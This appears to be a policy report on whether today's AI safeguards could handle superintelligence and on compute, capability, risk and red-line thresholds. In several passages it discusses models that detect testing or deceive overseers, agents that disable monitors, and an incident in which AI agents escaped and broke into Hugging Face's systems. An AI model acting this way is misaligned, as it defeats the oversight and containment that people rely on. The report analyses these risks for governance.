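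The most prominent official statement on the question is a letter about the pace of AI that AISI's directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, sent to the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, on 29 November 2026. They wrote that current safety techniques have significant limitations, with "no reliable evidence they will be adequate for substantially more capable systems", according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. This leaves open the possibility that current techniques will turn out to work. They also wrote that there is no known method to fully ensure that models always act as their developers intend, according to HeadTopics' *KI-Watchdog warnt vor selbstentwickelnden Nachfolgern*, but an adequate solution would not require a complete guarantee.

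The letter drew on three years of AISI's research and on data from OpenAI, Anthropic and independent groups, according to Inc. Russia. The average OpenAI researcher now directs AI agents that do the equivalent of almost six eight-hour workdays each day, up from about half a workday at the start of the year. If agents write more code and run more experiments than people can check, companies will have to use other AI systems to check the work, and any errors those systems miss could affect the next generation of models.

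De Zoete and Burnikell admit they are highly uncertain. Many of their figures are the companies' own estimates, and shortages of chips or training data could slow progress. But these caveats are mostly about when much stronger systems will arrive, and have little bearing on whether today's safeguards would work on them.

### Adding layers

Companies know that each of their safeguards can fail, so they combine several in the hope that one will catch what another misses. Geoffrey Irving, AISI's former chief scientist, told Tom Reed of the 80,000 Hours podcast in June 2026 that the leading companies all have roughly the same plan. They train models to have a good character, use models to help supervise other models, and monitor everything closely.

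Suppose a company has four layers, and each fails to stop a dangerous action one time in ten. If the failures are independent, all four fail together once in 10,000 cases:

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.0001

Now suppose that in 5% of cases a single cause defeats all four layers at once. Each layer can still fail one time in ten overall, so tests of the separate layers would give the same results as before. In the other 95% of cases, each layer would then fail about 5.3% of the time, and the chance that all four fail is:

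0.05 + 0.95 × 0.053⁴ ≈ 0.05

The risk is now about 5%, or 500 times as high. A fifth layer with the same weakness would hardly reduce it. The company would do better to make the shared cause less likely or to add a safeguard that this cause does not affect.

For AI, the most worrying shared cause of safeguard failures is a model that can tell when people are testing it, because it could make both its alignment and the monitors look better than they are. An agent that took over the monitors' servers could switch off all the monitors. Managers under pressure to meet a deadline might weaken several safeguards at once.

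In the Hugging Face break-in, both isolation and monitoring failed. Nobody has measured how strongly the failures of different safeguards are linked, and without that number a company can't reliably estimate the total risk from the failure rates of its individual safeguards.

### The argument that nobody has a solution

The case against today's safeguards has four premises:

1. Present methods sometimes fail, even on today's systems.
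2. Methods that work on weaker systems may not work on systems that surpass people.
3. The first serious failure of such a system may be irreversible.
4. Competition leaves too little time to find and test something better.

Hardly anyone disputes that present methods sometimes fail, since AISI has got past the safeguards of every system it has tested. Optimists can reply that engineers improve every technology by finding its faults, and The Indian Express' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* says that AI companies try to fix the gaps AISI reports to them. Zvi Mowshowitz, a persistent critic of the companies, grants that safeguards solve most problems with today's systems in practice. But small failure rates matter more as use grows. OpenAI's monitor flagged about one in 1,600 of GPT-6 Astra's coding tasks as severe, or more than 600 per million. People can live with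 that if the worst result is some deleted data, but not if one of the 600 is a successful attempt to escape control.

Irving and Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, have long disagreed about whether good behaviour carries over to much stronger systems. Irving told Reed that they discussed it in 2018 or 2019, when both worked at OpenAI. Amodei expected that a model trained to behave well would continue to do so as it grew. Irving expects a "phase shift" when models become more intelligent than the people supervising them, and none of today's evidence comes from beyond that point. He also saw training fail to carry over at DeepMind. Its Sparrow model had learned to avoid racism when answering factual questions, but after researchers trained it on poetry too, it readily wrote racist poems.

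Adrià Garriga-Alonso, a former alignment researcher at Redwood Research, is among those who expect good behaviour to carry over. He argues in Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* that models now understand human values fairly well because they learn from human writing. As recently as 2019, leading researchers were debating whether AI could ever understand them. Jan Leike, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, adds that developers can improve their safeguards step by step along with their models. If each model is only a little stronger than one they have already studied, they don't have to leap straight from today's systems to superintelligence.

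This is a good reply, but it assumes that small gains in ability bring only small changes in safety. Astra can control its written reasoning far better than its predecessor, so at least one property that monitors depend on can change a lot in one generation. A model can also understand human values without acting on them. Irving accepts that better models may generalise better, but thinks companies rely on this too much.

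Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, and Nate Soares take the most pessimistic view. In their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they compare training to evolution, which selected humans for having children, but humans invented contraception. Training could likewise produce a system whose aims match its developers' wishes only in situations like those it was trained in. A superintelligence would have many options no earlier system had, and might choose ones its developers never imagined. MIRI's *The Problem* (2024) concludes that smarter-than-human AI would bring "an unprecedented catastrophe" if anyone developed it this decade. The comparison with evolution has a weakness, because evolution could not examine humans and correct their aims, while developers can study a model's internals and retrain it. This is reassuring only to the extent that developers can read those internals,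 which so far they can do only in part.

Alignment differs from most engineering because developers might not get another chance after a serious enough failure. If an experiment to make a model more capable fails, they have a weak model and can try again. Yudkowsky and Soares compare alignment to launching a space probe, which engineers can test on the ground but can't repair once it is far away.

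Garriga-Alonso replies that people can fail at alignment many times and still learn from their mistakes. He thinks no new model will suddenly gain a decisive advantage over everyone else, because models cost so much to train, improve slowly during training and have progressed smoothly so far. Suppose researchers needed to see 50 serious failures before they could prevent them. Humanity would have a 95% chance of surviving all 50 if one serious failure in 1,000 is irreversible, but only about a 60% chance if one in 100 is. Smooth progress suggests that the rate of irreversible failures is low for today's models. It is less reassuring about future ones, because the rate could rise as systems get better at hiding failures that people would otherwise notice and learn from.

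How much time there is to find a solution is the most political part of the argument. CBS News reports that Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 after working on pretraining there and at OpenAI, wrote that the companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence". Irving told Reed that superintelligence could arrive within two to three years, though he allows it might take 10 to 20. But the companies are choosing to compete, and Irving thinks that fewer than ten people, mostly company heads and political leaders, could slow the race if they agreed to.

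Amodei argues that competition can even help spread safety practices. He asks job candidates who choose Anthropic because of a safety practice to tell the companies they turned down why, and says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. He calls this effect a "Race to the Top". Zvi Mowshowitz likes the tactic, but objects that Anthropic also speeds up the race to superintelligence by staying in front, and that the practices it spreads are still far from adequate. Competition gives more reason to fear that a solution will come too late, or that some companies won't adopt it, than to conclude that none is known.

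Together, the premises strongly support the conclusion that nobody has shown today's methods to be adequate for superintelligence. They give weaker support to the conclusion that no adequate method is known, since some mixture of current methods might work. Irving thinks such a mixture could work but sees no strong argument that it will. Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's alignment science lead, comes closer to saying that no adequate method is known. He believes the company is trying its best, but wrote that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence", according to CBS News.

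### Is control impossible?

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, argues that people can never fully control an AI much smarter than they are. In *On Controllability of AI* (2020), he gives the example of a passenger who tells a self-driving car to stop. A car under explicit control stops at once, even in the middle of a motorway. Under implicit control, it waits until it reaches a safe place. Under aligned control, it guesses that the passenger needs a toilet and drives to a rest stop. Under delegated control, it doesn't wait for orders, and might take the passenger to a gym because exercise would be good for them. The car can avoid the dangers of obeying an order literally only by using its own judgement, so the passenger gives up control to gain safety.

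Yampolskiy also draws on the result in computer science that no general procedure can decide, for every possible program, whether it will ever do some particular thing. But engineers don't have to check every possible program. They can write one that is easy to check, and they have already proved important properties of some real software. Nobody knows how to prove such properties for a large trained model, though it may be possible.

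Yampolskiy's argument also depends on how much safety is enough. In *Talking AI Doom with Dr. Claire Berlinski & Friends*, Shapira links to a statement of the impossibility claim, according to which people can at best hope for "safer AI", never 100% safe AI, and this isn't enough when humanity's existence is at stake. One objection is that no aircraft or power station is 100% safe either. Yampolskiy's side can answer that an aircraft crash leaves other people alive, while even a tiny risk of extinction becomes a near certainty if it continues for long enough. At a constant 0.1% a year, the risk reaches 63% after 1,000 years.

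By contrast, a risk that starts at 0.1% a year and halves every decade adds up to less than 2%, however long people use AI. So people could keep the total risk low without making AI perfectly safe, as long as their safeguards improved faster than the dangers grew. Yampolskiy has good reasons to doubt that anyone can guarantee complete safety, but he has not shown that an adequate solution is impossible.

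Many people who want to stop the AI race think alignment can be solved. Soares regards it as an engineering challenge that will take time, according to DT Next's *Loss of control*, and TIME's 2024 profile *Geoffrey Irving* reports that Irving also called it solvable. If they are right, a pause could give researchers the time they need, but if Yampolskiy is right, more time for research would not help and only a permanent ban would do.

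### Can careful work make the risk very small?

Amodei thinks the chance of disaster from AI depends on how carefully developers train a model, how well they can see what it is doing inside, and whether they hold it back when something looks wrong, so he considers it a mistake to treat that chance as fixed. AI systems can also help defend against other AI that someone has built carelessly or uses maliciously. He accepts that no one can reduce the risks to zero, but believes that "with the right choices, we can make them very small".

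Careful engineering and strict operating rules made flying and nuclear power much safer, and Amodei is surely right that a careless developer is more dangerous than a careful one. But it doesn't follow that a careful developer is safe enough. Zvi Mowshowitz objects that Amodei asserts this without argument. He wants a better safety case and an explanation of how Anthropic would find out if it were wrong.

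Some researchers have become much more optimistic. According to Transformer, David Dalrymple, a programme director at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, lowered his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%, even if alignment research makes no more progress. Garriga-Alonso left his safety job because he saw no point in more speculative alignment work. Their change of mind is significant because both have worked on the problem, but even Dalrymple's new estimate is much higher than what most people would call very small.

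Alex Turner, a former Google DeepMind researcher, is encouraged by progress in alignment but puts the chance of doom at 25%, according to Shapira in *Google DeepMind AI Safety Researcher Who Just RESIGNED Says P(Doom) is 25%*. He resigned over the company's Pentagon contract, which he said had no binding restrictions against autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. Alignment alone would not be an adequate solution, because it does not stop owners from misusing their systems.

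The most ambitious plan is to have AI solve alignment. People would align a system about as capable as a human researcher, which would help align a stronger one, and so on. Anthropic's experiment with Claude Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8 was a small step toward this, but it covered only failures researchers could already measure.

Errors could also build up along the chain. If each generation has a 99% chance of passing on its intended aims, those aims have an 82% chance of surviving 20 handovers. Supporters would object that this calculation assumes no generation repairs an earlier mistake. A well-aligned system might notice that its predecessor had drifted, but a badly aligned one might hide the drift. The plan works only if corrections outpace new errors, and experiments with one or two handovers provide little evidence about whether they would.

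Irving is more hopeful about how people might supervise a smarter system than his estimate of the risk suggests. He told Reed that Lyndon Johnson, as majority leader of the US Senate, would watch members leave the chamber and call a vote when enough of his opponents were away. A rival just as skilled could have pointed out the trick, and the other senators could then have changed the rule that let Johnson choose when to vote. Debate, a training method Irving helped propose, relies on the same kind of rivalry between AI systems.

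His new non-profit, Resolution, is using mathematical models and small experiments to study problems that might appear only once AI exceeds human ability. It plans to have AI systems propose theorems, look for counterexamples and check proofs, though people would still have to judge whether the theorems describe real AI systems. Proof that a popular method must fail would also be useful, because companies could abandon the method before relying on it.

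### AI as a normal technology

Others doubt that the world needs a special solution to existential risk from AI. In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, the science writer Philip Ball calls the idea that AI could destroy humanity a story imposed by the AI industry. The industry does gain when people believe its products are immensely powerful, but that does not settle whether the claim is true, and Irving and AISI do not sell AI models.

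Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, make a much fuller case in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to change the world as electricity did, over decades and under human control. They distinguish between inventing new methods, building useful products and adopting those products, each of which takes time. A model might learn in a month to plan a surgical operation, but hospitals would need years to test it, train their staff and settle who is liable for mistakes. People usually adopt more dangerous uses more slowly.

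They also distinguish an AI's capability from its power. Even a brilliant system can do little harm if nobody gives it access to money, machines or networks. People can limit that access, audit what the system does and build in automatic shut-offs, all without solving alignment. To prevent misuse, they would rather strengthen the targets, for example with email filters that stop fraudulent messages whether a person or an AI wrote them. They want governments to build resilience, which would help even if their forecast is wrong. They oppose keeping powerful AI in a few hands, because a single failure could then do more damage. On this view, AI would be made safe by many measures rather than one solution, as electricity was by fuses, wiring rules and inspections.

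Persuasion's *AI Alignment Is Impossible* gives two possible reasons why AI would not kill everyone: it can't, or it doesn't want to. The essay argues that companies are working hard to remove the first reason. Narayanan and Kapoor can answer that what an AI can do depends on its access as well as its intelligence, and that people decide how much access it gets.

The main difficulty for these safeguards is that AI could be dangerous inside the company that builds it, long before hospitals or banks adopt it. According to Inc. Russia, De Zoete and Burnikell warn that companies increasingly use their strongest models internally for months before release, and may never release some of them. In the Hugging Face attack, agents also gained access that nobody had given them. Newsroom America reports that Irving thinks the skills an AI would need to kill everyone, such as hacking and planning, are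 very close to those that companies deliberately train for.

The same attack offers some support for the opposite view. DT Next notes that the agents escaped through vulnerabilities OpenAI had missed, so better conventional security might have stopped them. Narayanan and Kapoor make a good case that AI will spread slowly through the economy and that great intelligence does not automatically bring power. Their case is weakest for AI that improves AI inside a few companies, where adoption can be fast and outsiders see little.

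Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, rejects the threat for different reasons. He thinks that large language models, the kind of AI behind today's chatbots, will not reach human-level intelligence, and that intelligence does not bring a desire to dominate. He has compared the debate over existential risk to worrying in 1920 about the safety of turbojets, before anyone had built one. He proposes a different design that would pursue goals set by people, within built-in limits.

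OpenAI's mathematical results make it harder to believe that language models are close to their limit. But they don't refute LeCun, because a computer can check many mathematical answers, and models may stay much weaker at work that needs judgement or long-term planning. Irving also sees this as the largest uncertainty in his forecast. If superintelligence needs a new design, today's safety tests will reveal even less about it. LeCun may be right that nobody can make such a system safe before knowing how it works, but its first designers would still need to make it safe before building a version that could escape control.

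### Facts and acceptable risk

Two people could agree on every fact about AI and still disagree about whether its safeguards are adequate. Suppose both accept the lower end of Dalrymple's estimate, a 5% chance of extinction. One expects AI to cure most diseases and thinks the risk is worth taking. The other thinks nobody has the right to risk 8 billion lives. More research could change the 5% estimate but could not settle how much risk to accept.

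| Question | What the dispute is about | What could settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Will good behaviour carry over to systems that surpass people? | Facts | A tested theory, or experience with such systems, which might come too late |
| How often would a serious failure be irreversible? | Facts | Near misses, but only in part |
| Can an AI gain power that nobody gives it? | Facts | Attempted escapes and tests of containment |
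| Can people control a superintelligence at all? | Facts, once people agree on what counts as control | A proof either way, or a working example |
| How much risk are faster cures and economic growth worth? | Acceptable risk | A political decision |
| Must developers prove safety, or critics prove danger? | Acceptable risk | Laws or agreements |

Irving's argument for a pause depends on both a forecast and a value judgment. He told Reed that existing models could keep the economy growing for years, which may be wrong. He also admits that stronger models would do more, probably at lower cost, but says he would rather give that up than keep "massively rolling the dice". Someone who shares his forecast could still choose the stronger models.

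The burden of proof may matter most while the facts remain uncertain. Amodei says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. Under that rule, a company continues until it has evidence of danger, so development goes on when there is little evidence either way. The rule in nuclear power, which requires evidence of safety before a company may start, would stop development in the same situation.

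Britain has not yet chosen a standard for acceptable risk from AI. In November 2026, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* listed ten gaps in how the country regulates AI, beginning with the need to define the harms and acceptable risks. Until a government defines them, each company decides how much risk to impose on everyone else.

Irving expects that what people do in the next two to ten years will determine whether humanity survives, and he warns against letting unresolved disputes delay urgent decisions. If he is right, governments will have to decide what level of danger calls for action before researchers agree on how great the danger is.

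## Kinds of threshold

A threshold is a point, set in advance, above which developers or governments must examine an AI system more closely, add safeguards or stop. Setting it in advance matters because a company that has just spent heavily on a model has a strong reason to judge the danger acceptable. Four kinds of threshold are in use or under discussion.

| Kind | What it limits | Example |
|---|---|---|
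| Compute threshold | The computation that goes into training a model | More than 10²⁵ operations |
| Capability threshold | What a model can do | It can guide a novice through making a biological weapon |
| Risk threshold | The probability and severity of harm | It adds more than 1 in 10,000 to the yearly chance of a mass attack |
| Red line | A capability, behaviour or use that no safeguard would excuse | It copies itself without human approval |

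A single hard case helps to compare all four. Suppose a small company trains a model with 30 billion parameters for a few million dollars, largely on a stronger model's answers. The model turns out to be able to do most of an AI research team's work. It has harmed nobody, but it could greatly speed up the development of more dangerous systems. At two bytes per parameter it takes up 60 gigabytes, so a thief could copy it onto a memory stick.

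### Compute thresholds

Developers can estimate the computation for a training run before they start it. For every token of training text, a model performs about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. The usual estimate is therefore:

training computation ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Training a model with 100 billion parameters takes 6 × 10¹¹ operations per token, so training it on 15 trillion tokens takes 9 × 10²⁴ operations. Training it on 20 trillion tokens takes 1.2 × 10²⁵.

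Those two models fall on opposite sides of a threshold in the European Union's AI Act. The Act classifies general-purpose models that took more than 10²⁵ operations to train as posing "systemic risk" (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024, *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*). Developers may still build and sell such models, but they have to evaluate them, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft and attack. A 2023 US executive order set a higher threshold of 10²⁶ operations, above which companies had to notify the government and report the results of safety tests. Donald Trump later rescinded the order.

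Koessler and her colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research institute, think a compute threshold should serve only as an initial filter. Computation is easy to measure and forecast. More computation tends to make a model more capable, and more capable models tend to be more dangerous, but both relationships are only rough. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) similarly calls thresholds "often imperfect but necessary tools". It says lawmakers should be able to replace the measure, as well as the numerical limit, when technology changes.

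The small company's model would fall below the EU AI Act's compute threshold. Training it on 10 trillion tokens would take 1.8 × 10²⁴ operations, less than a fifth of the limit. The formula counts only the model's own training, not the much larger amount of computation used to train the stronger model it learned from. The Act also lets the European Commission put a model below the limit in the systemic-risk category, but officials would first have to find out what the model can do.

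Lowering the limit to 10²⁴ would catch this model, but it would also catch many harmless ones, and the solution would not last. If the computation needed for a given ability keeps falling about threefold a year, an equally capable model would need only about 7 × 10²² operations three years later. Compute thresholds are much better for finding the largest training runs, which the hardwired pause would restrict, than for finding a dangerous model trained with little compute.

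### Capability thresholds

A capability threshold avoids this problem because it depends on what the model can do. Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea in 2023, describes a way to use such thresholds in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Carnegie Endowment, 2024). Under an if-then commitment, if a model has a certain capability, the developer must have certain safeguards in place and will delay the model's release or further development until it does. Karnofsky calls the capability a tripwire. By 2024, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had published policies along these lines.

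His main example is a model whose coaching would give a malicious novice a substantial chance of making and releasing a catastrophic weapon. The developer could release the model only if even determined users would reliably fail to get such help from the released version. It would also have to store the weights so securely that terrorists would be highly unlikely to steal them. If the developer could not do both, it should not release the model or even keep it.

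People who disagree about how soon AI will become dangerous can still agree on such a rule. Those who expect the capability next year will expect strong safeguards then, and those who think it will never arrive can accept the rule because it would require little more than some testing.

In Karnofsky (2024), *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, he gives five criteria for a good tripwire:

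- There is a plausible way the capability could harm society.
- The safeguards may be difficult enough to need long preparation. Developers should simply adopt cheap ones as soon as a risk seems plausible.
- Without safeguards, there is a real chance of more than $100 billion in damage, or a substantial chance of more than $10 billion.
- The description is clear enough to guide the design of a very demanding test.
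- The capability might appear fairly soon.

The damage criterion accounts for how people would respond. AI could help criminals commit large-scale fraud, for instance, but banks would probably improve their defences after the first cases, so fraud might not meet the criterion. This reasoning works only for harms that leave time to respond.

Karnofsky uses the term "limit eval" for the hardest relevant test that people could run within about a year. For example, a model might have to coach an amateur through a safe laboratory task as difficult as making a weapon. Most evaluations are far easier than the task people are worried about. A model that can't answer exam questions in biology probably can't guide someone through making a weapon, but one that answers them all may or may not be able to. If a model passes a limit eval, no practical test is left that could show it lacks the dangerous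 capability, so Karnofsky thinks developers should act as though it may well have it.

He proposes six tripwires: two for chemical and biological weapons, two for hacking, one for persuasion and one for AI research. A model would cross the research tripwire if it could do all the work of the main research teams at a top AI company, or the equivalent, at a similar cost. It would also cross it if it could make AI progress dramatically faster than it was from 2022 to 2024.

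The small company's model does most of the research but not all of it, so it might not meet the first condition, though it could still meet the second. If it did 80% of the work almost instantly and people took as long as before over the remaining 20%, research would be up to five times as fast. But a company with too few chips to run many experiments might not see that speed-up, and a thief with a large data centre could get much more out of the same model. The threshold should therefore be based on what the model could do with plenty of computing power, whatever its owner has done with it so far.

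For this tripwire, Karnofsky wants security that could withstand a well-resourced espionage programme. He also wants a plan for preventing and detecting AI that seeks power for itself, ideally one with wide support among alignment researchers. A small company could hardly provide that security, and no plan yet has that much support, so applying the commitment strictly would mean stopping.

Karnofsky presents his list as a sketch, based on discussions with experts and rough estimates of damage. He discloses that he is married to Anthropic's president and has a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI through her. His research tripwire would still place heavy demands on both companies, so he seems unlikely to have written it to suit them.

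A more general weakness is that capability is only part of risk. The danger from a model that can help make weapons also depends on how many people want to use it that way and how well society can defend itself. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) found that most AI companies' thresholds for hacking were not grounded in specific threats. Two companies could also set thresholds for hacking and biology that sound equally strict but allow very different amounts of harm.

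### Risk thresholds

A risk threshold directly states the highest acceptable probability of a given level of harm. Koessler and colleagues see several advantages in this. Regulators could apply the same limit to deaths from hacking and from engineered viruses, and companies would find it harder to call a risk acceptable after the fact. Companies could also choose the cheapest safeguards that bring the risk below the limit, instead of following rules that may soon be out of date.

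They recommend using the limit mainly to set capability thresholds. Suppose a government will tolerate an added risk of 1 in 10,000 a year that someone carries out a mass attack with AI's help, and 1,000 people a year would attempt one. The most that AI may add to each attempt's chance of success is:

(1 ÷ 10,000) ÷ 1,000 = 1 ÷ 10,000,000

If safeguards stop 99% of attempts to get the model's help, the model without them could add up to 1 in 100,000 to each attempt's chance of success. The company would then work out how much biological skill a model needs to give that much help. That level of skill would become the capability threshold, and stopping 99% of attempts would become the required safeguard.

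Nobody can measure a chance as small as the limit of 1 in 10 million. If 300 novices tried to make a weapon with a model's help and all failed, researchers could be 95% confident only that the true chance of success was below about 1%, which is 100,000 times the limit. They would need about 30 million failures in a row to show that the model met the limit. The trial would also be indefensible, because a success would mean that someone had made a real weapon. Researchers can substitute a harmless task, but then they have to guess how closely it resembles the real one.

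The figure of 1,000 attempts would be a guess too. If the true number were 10,000, the limit for each attempt would fall to 1 in 100 million. Koessler and colleagues point out that the relevant knowledge is divided between governments, which have intelligence about possible attackers, and companies, which know what their models can do and how people use them.

Assessors can make the problem easier by splitting an attack into steps, from the first idea to the release of the weapon, and asking different experts about each. Suppose there are five steps, and AI gives an attacker who would otherwise have no chance a 4% chance of completing each one. The chance of completing all five is 0.04⁵, or about 1 in 10 million, which just meets the limit. But if the true chance at each step is 8%, the overall chance is 32 times as high. An expert could easily confuse 4% with 8%, and nobody would notice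 the error until an attack succeeded.

A strict limit would also give companies a reason to produce low estimates. Koessler and colleagues suggest using outside assessors with varied backgrounds and having regulators check the results. Until estimates become more reliable, they think risk thresholds should inform decisions rather than determine them. A company whose estimate exceeds the limit might have to notify its board or a regulator, or run more tests, but would not automatically have to stop the project. This is the right role for thresholds at present, because a calculation that can easily be wrong by a factor of 32 is not a sound basis for approving a dangerous model, though it can show which assumption matters most.

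#### Limits in nuclear power and aviation

Other industries already use numerical limits. The figures below come from Koessler and colleagues and from Behrens and Özcan's *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds*, which compares four industries.

| Industry | Event | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| US aviation | A failure that prevents safe flight and landing | 1 in a billion per flight-hour |
| US nuclear power | Damage to a reactor's core | 1 in 10,000 per reactor each year |
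| US nuclear power | A large release of radioactive material | 1 in a million per reactor each year |
| UK nuclear power | Death of a member of the public | Unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant each year; broadly acceptable below 1 in a million |

A country with 100 reactors, all exactly at the US limit for core damage, would expect one damaged core a century. In Britain, operators must also keep reducing risks that fall between the country's two limits until a further reduction would cost grossly more than it was worth.

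Evan Hubinger of Anthropic estimates a chance of over 10% that AI kills all humans in the next decade, or about 1% a year. That is 100 times the risk of death that the UK nuclear industry considers unacceptable. His figure is a personal judgement, whereas a nuclear operator has to support its estimate with engineering evidence. Even if he overestimates the risk tenfold, the actual risk would still be ten times the British limit.

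Risk limits from other industries do not settle what the limit for AI should be. For accidents that kill 1,000 people, Koessler and colleagues cite limits ranging from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion a year. Extinction would kill about 8 million times as many people, so matching the expected deaths under even the most lenient of those limits would mean capping the risk of extinction at about 1 in 8 trillion a year. No evidence could show that an AI system met that standard. A government could choose a looser one because AI's benefits may be so large, but it would have to defend that choice openly.

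Many industries got safety limits only after accidents. Behrens and Özcan note that the United States introduced safety rules for federal dams in 1978, after several had failed, including the Teton Dam in 1976. With an existential threat, governments can't wait for an accident to persuade everyone that limits are needed.

#### What counts as the model's risk?

The small company's research model raises a different problem, because most of the danger would come from the systems it helps to build. Koessler and colleagues explain that a regulator has to decide which effects a risk threshold covers. If it covers only direct harm, the model might pass easily. The model might also pass if the threshold covers only harm within 12 months, because its successors take longer to arrive. If the threshold covers everything that follows, two honest teams might estimate the risk at 1 in 100 and 1 in 100,000,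 and so reach opposite decisions under a limit of 1 in 10,000.

The company could also argue that a competitor will soon have a similar model, so its own adds almost nothing to the danger. Every company could make the same argument, and together they could create a large risk that none accepted responsibility for. A regulator could prevent this by measuring each model's added risk against a world in which no company has such a model.

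### Red lines

A developer that reaches a tripwire may go ahead once it has the right safeguards, but a red line marks something that people consider unacceptable whatever the safeguards. The World Economic Forum (2025) distinguishes between red lines for how people use AI and red lines for how AI systems behave. A ban on using AI to make biological weapons would be a red line for use, and a ban on AI that copies itself without permission would be a red line for behavior.

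On 10 and 11 March 2024, Chinese and Western experts met in Beijing for the second of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS). According to the newsletter AI Safety in China, 24 people signed the resulting statement, including Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton, the computer scientist Andrew Yao and Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* recalls how scientists and governments cooperated to avert nuclear war during the Cold War. It proposes five red lines, against AI systems that:

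- copy or improve themselves autonomously
- seek power
- help people develop weapons of mass destruction
- carry out cyberattacks
- deceive people

The self-improvement line is the one relevant to the small company's model. It would let AI improve itself only with "explicit human approval and assistance". A model that does most AI research, while people do the rest and approve the results, does not clearly cross this line. If the model proposed 500 changes to its successor every day and a tired employee approved them all with one click, the company could still claim that it had not crossed the line. The line would need a minimum standard for approval, such as requiring that the person understand each change and have time to reject it.

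The group met again in Venice that September to discuss enforcement and called for preparations for an AI emergency, according to *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024). A year later, during the UN General Assembly, campaigners launched the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, which urged governments to agree on red lines, with robust enforcement, by the end of 2026. More than 300 prominent people have signed it, including 11 former heads of state and ministers and 15 winners of a Nobel Prize or the Turing Award.

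Such broad support is easier to get for the principle than for particular lines. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks Athens 2025 Report* (2026) lists seven areas in which participants at a meeting suggested red lines, though they did not fully agree on the specific lines. The areas include loss of control and weapons of mass destruction, but also children's safety and human rights. All seven may deserve laws, but a treaty covering all of them could take much longer to negotiate than one limited to existential threats.

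A declaration also has no effect on its own when someone crosses a red line. The World Economic Forum gives breaking into computer systems as an example of behaviour that red lines should rule out. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, and no international agreement specified what should happen next.

#### Researchers divided

For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) asked 25 researchers about red lines for automated AI research. They invited 182 people and held the interviews in August and September 2025. Eleven interviewees were current or former employees of frontier AI companies, nine were academics, and the others worked elsewhere in industry or at non-profits. Twenty considered the automation of AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI, but the interviewees were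 split over whether red lines were a good way to deal with it.

Some doubted that anyone could define the threshold well. A benchmark score would be easy to check, but a model could reach it without being dangerous, or be dangerous without reaching it. "Autonomous self-improvement" is closer to the real concern, but nobody knows exactly how to measure it. One participant said that a loose definition might cover even ordinary tools for optimising code.

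Others thought enforcement would fail or would require too much surveillance, an objection Max Hodak also raised against a ban on training. A researcher at a frontier company called verification "a nightmare". These critics also worried that governments would set a threshold too early, which could block useful work, or too late for it to be useful.

A former frontier-company researcher described a red line as "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy". Supporters value red lines because a company facing a deadline can't negotiate a dangerous exception, although a fixed rule also prevents harmless ones.

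Almost all the participants favoured more transparency, such as mandatory reports on how far AI has automated a company's research. Only five clearly preferred transparency to fixed thresholds, so most of the support for it is not opposition to red lines. Transparency would also help outsiders see when a red line is crossed, since many participants expected companies to keep their best research models for internal use. The small company would escape a reporting duty that applied only above a compute threshold. A better rule would require any developer to report when a model starts doing most of the developer's research.

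The study is more useful for these arguments than for measuring opinion. Field and colleagues found ten of the participants through personal contacts and recommendations, and one researcher identified the themes in the interviews. The interviews took place before the Hugging Face attack and most of the acceleration in AI research that METR later measured at Anthropic, either of which could have changed people's minds.

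#### When a line looks wrong later

One participant predicted that any fixed threshold people set now would look "pretty silly" in hindsight, because AI might reach it without anything terrible happening, and a ban would have held back progress for nothing. By contrast, *Retroactive If-Then Commitments*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that companies should act on a threshold they could have set in the past. It imagines that in 2020 they had committed to pause AI development if models behaved deceptively or only pretended to share their developers' aims. Since models have now done such things or come close, it argues, companies should pause.

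The commitment is hypothetical, so nobody broke a promise. People in 2020 might also have pictured deception by a far more capable system than the ones that later showed it. Still, the post identifies a real danger, which is that people can get used to each new warning sign and then find each one too minor to justify stopping.

Governments therefore need to be able to revise thresholds, as Bommasani and colleagues recommend, without letting companies weaken them just as they start to apply. One way would be to let a regulator tighten a threshold immediately but require it to publish its evidence and wait a year before loosening one. The old threshold would still apply to any model that reached it during that year.

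## Noticing that a threshold has been crossed

A threshold is useful only if someone notices when a model crosses it. One of Anthropic's thresholds is the point at which AI doubles the speed of AI progress. In October 2026, while preparing to sell shares to the public, the company warned investors that it might not identify a significant acceleration until afterwards. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that a week later the company added that this had already happened. Anthropic was late even though it had written the definition and had better data than anyone else.

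### Tests that run out of hard tasks

METR finds a model's time horizon by fitting a curve to its success rates on tasks of different lengths. This works only if the model fails many of the longest tasks. Otherwise, METR has to guess where the curve would fall to 50% success.

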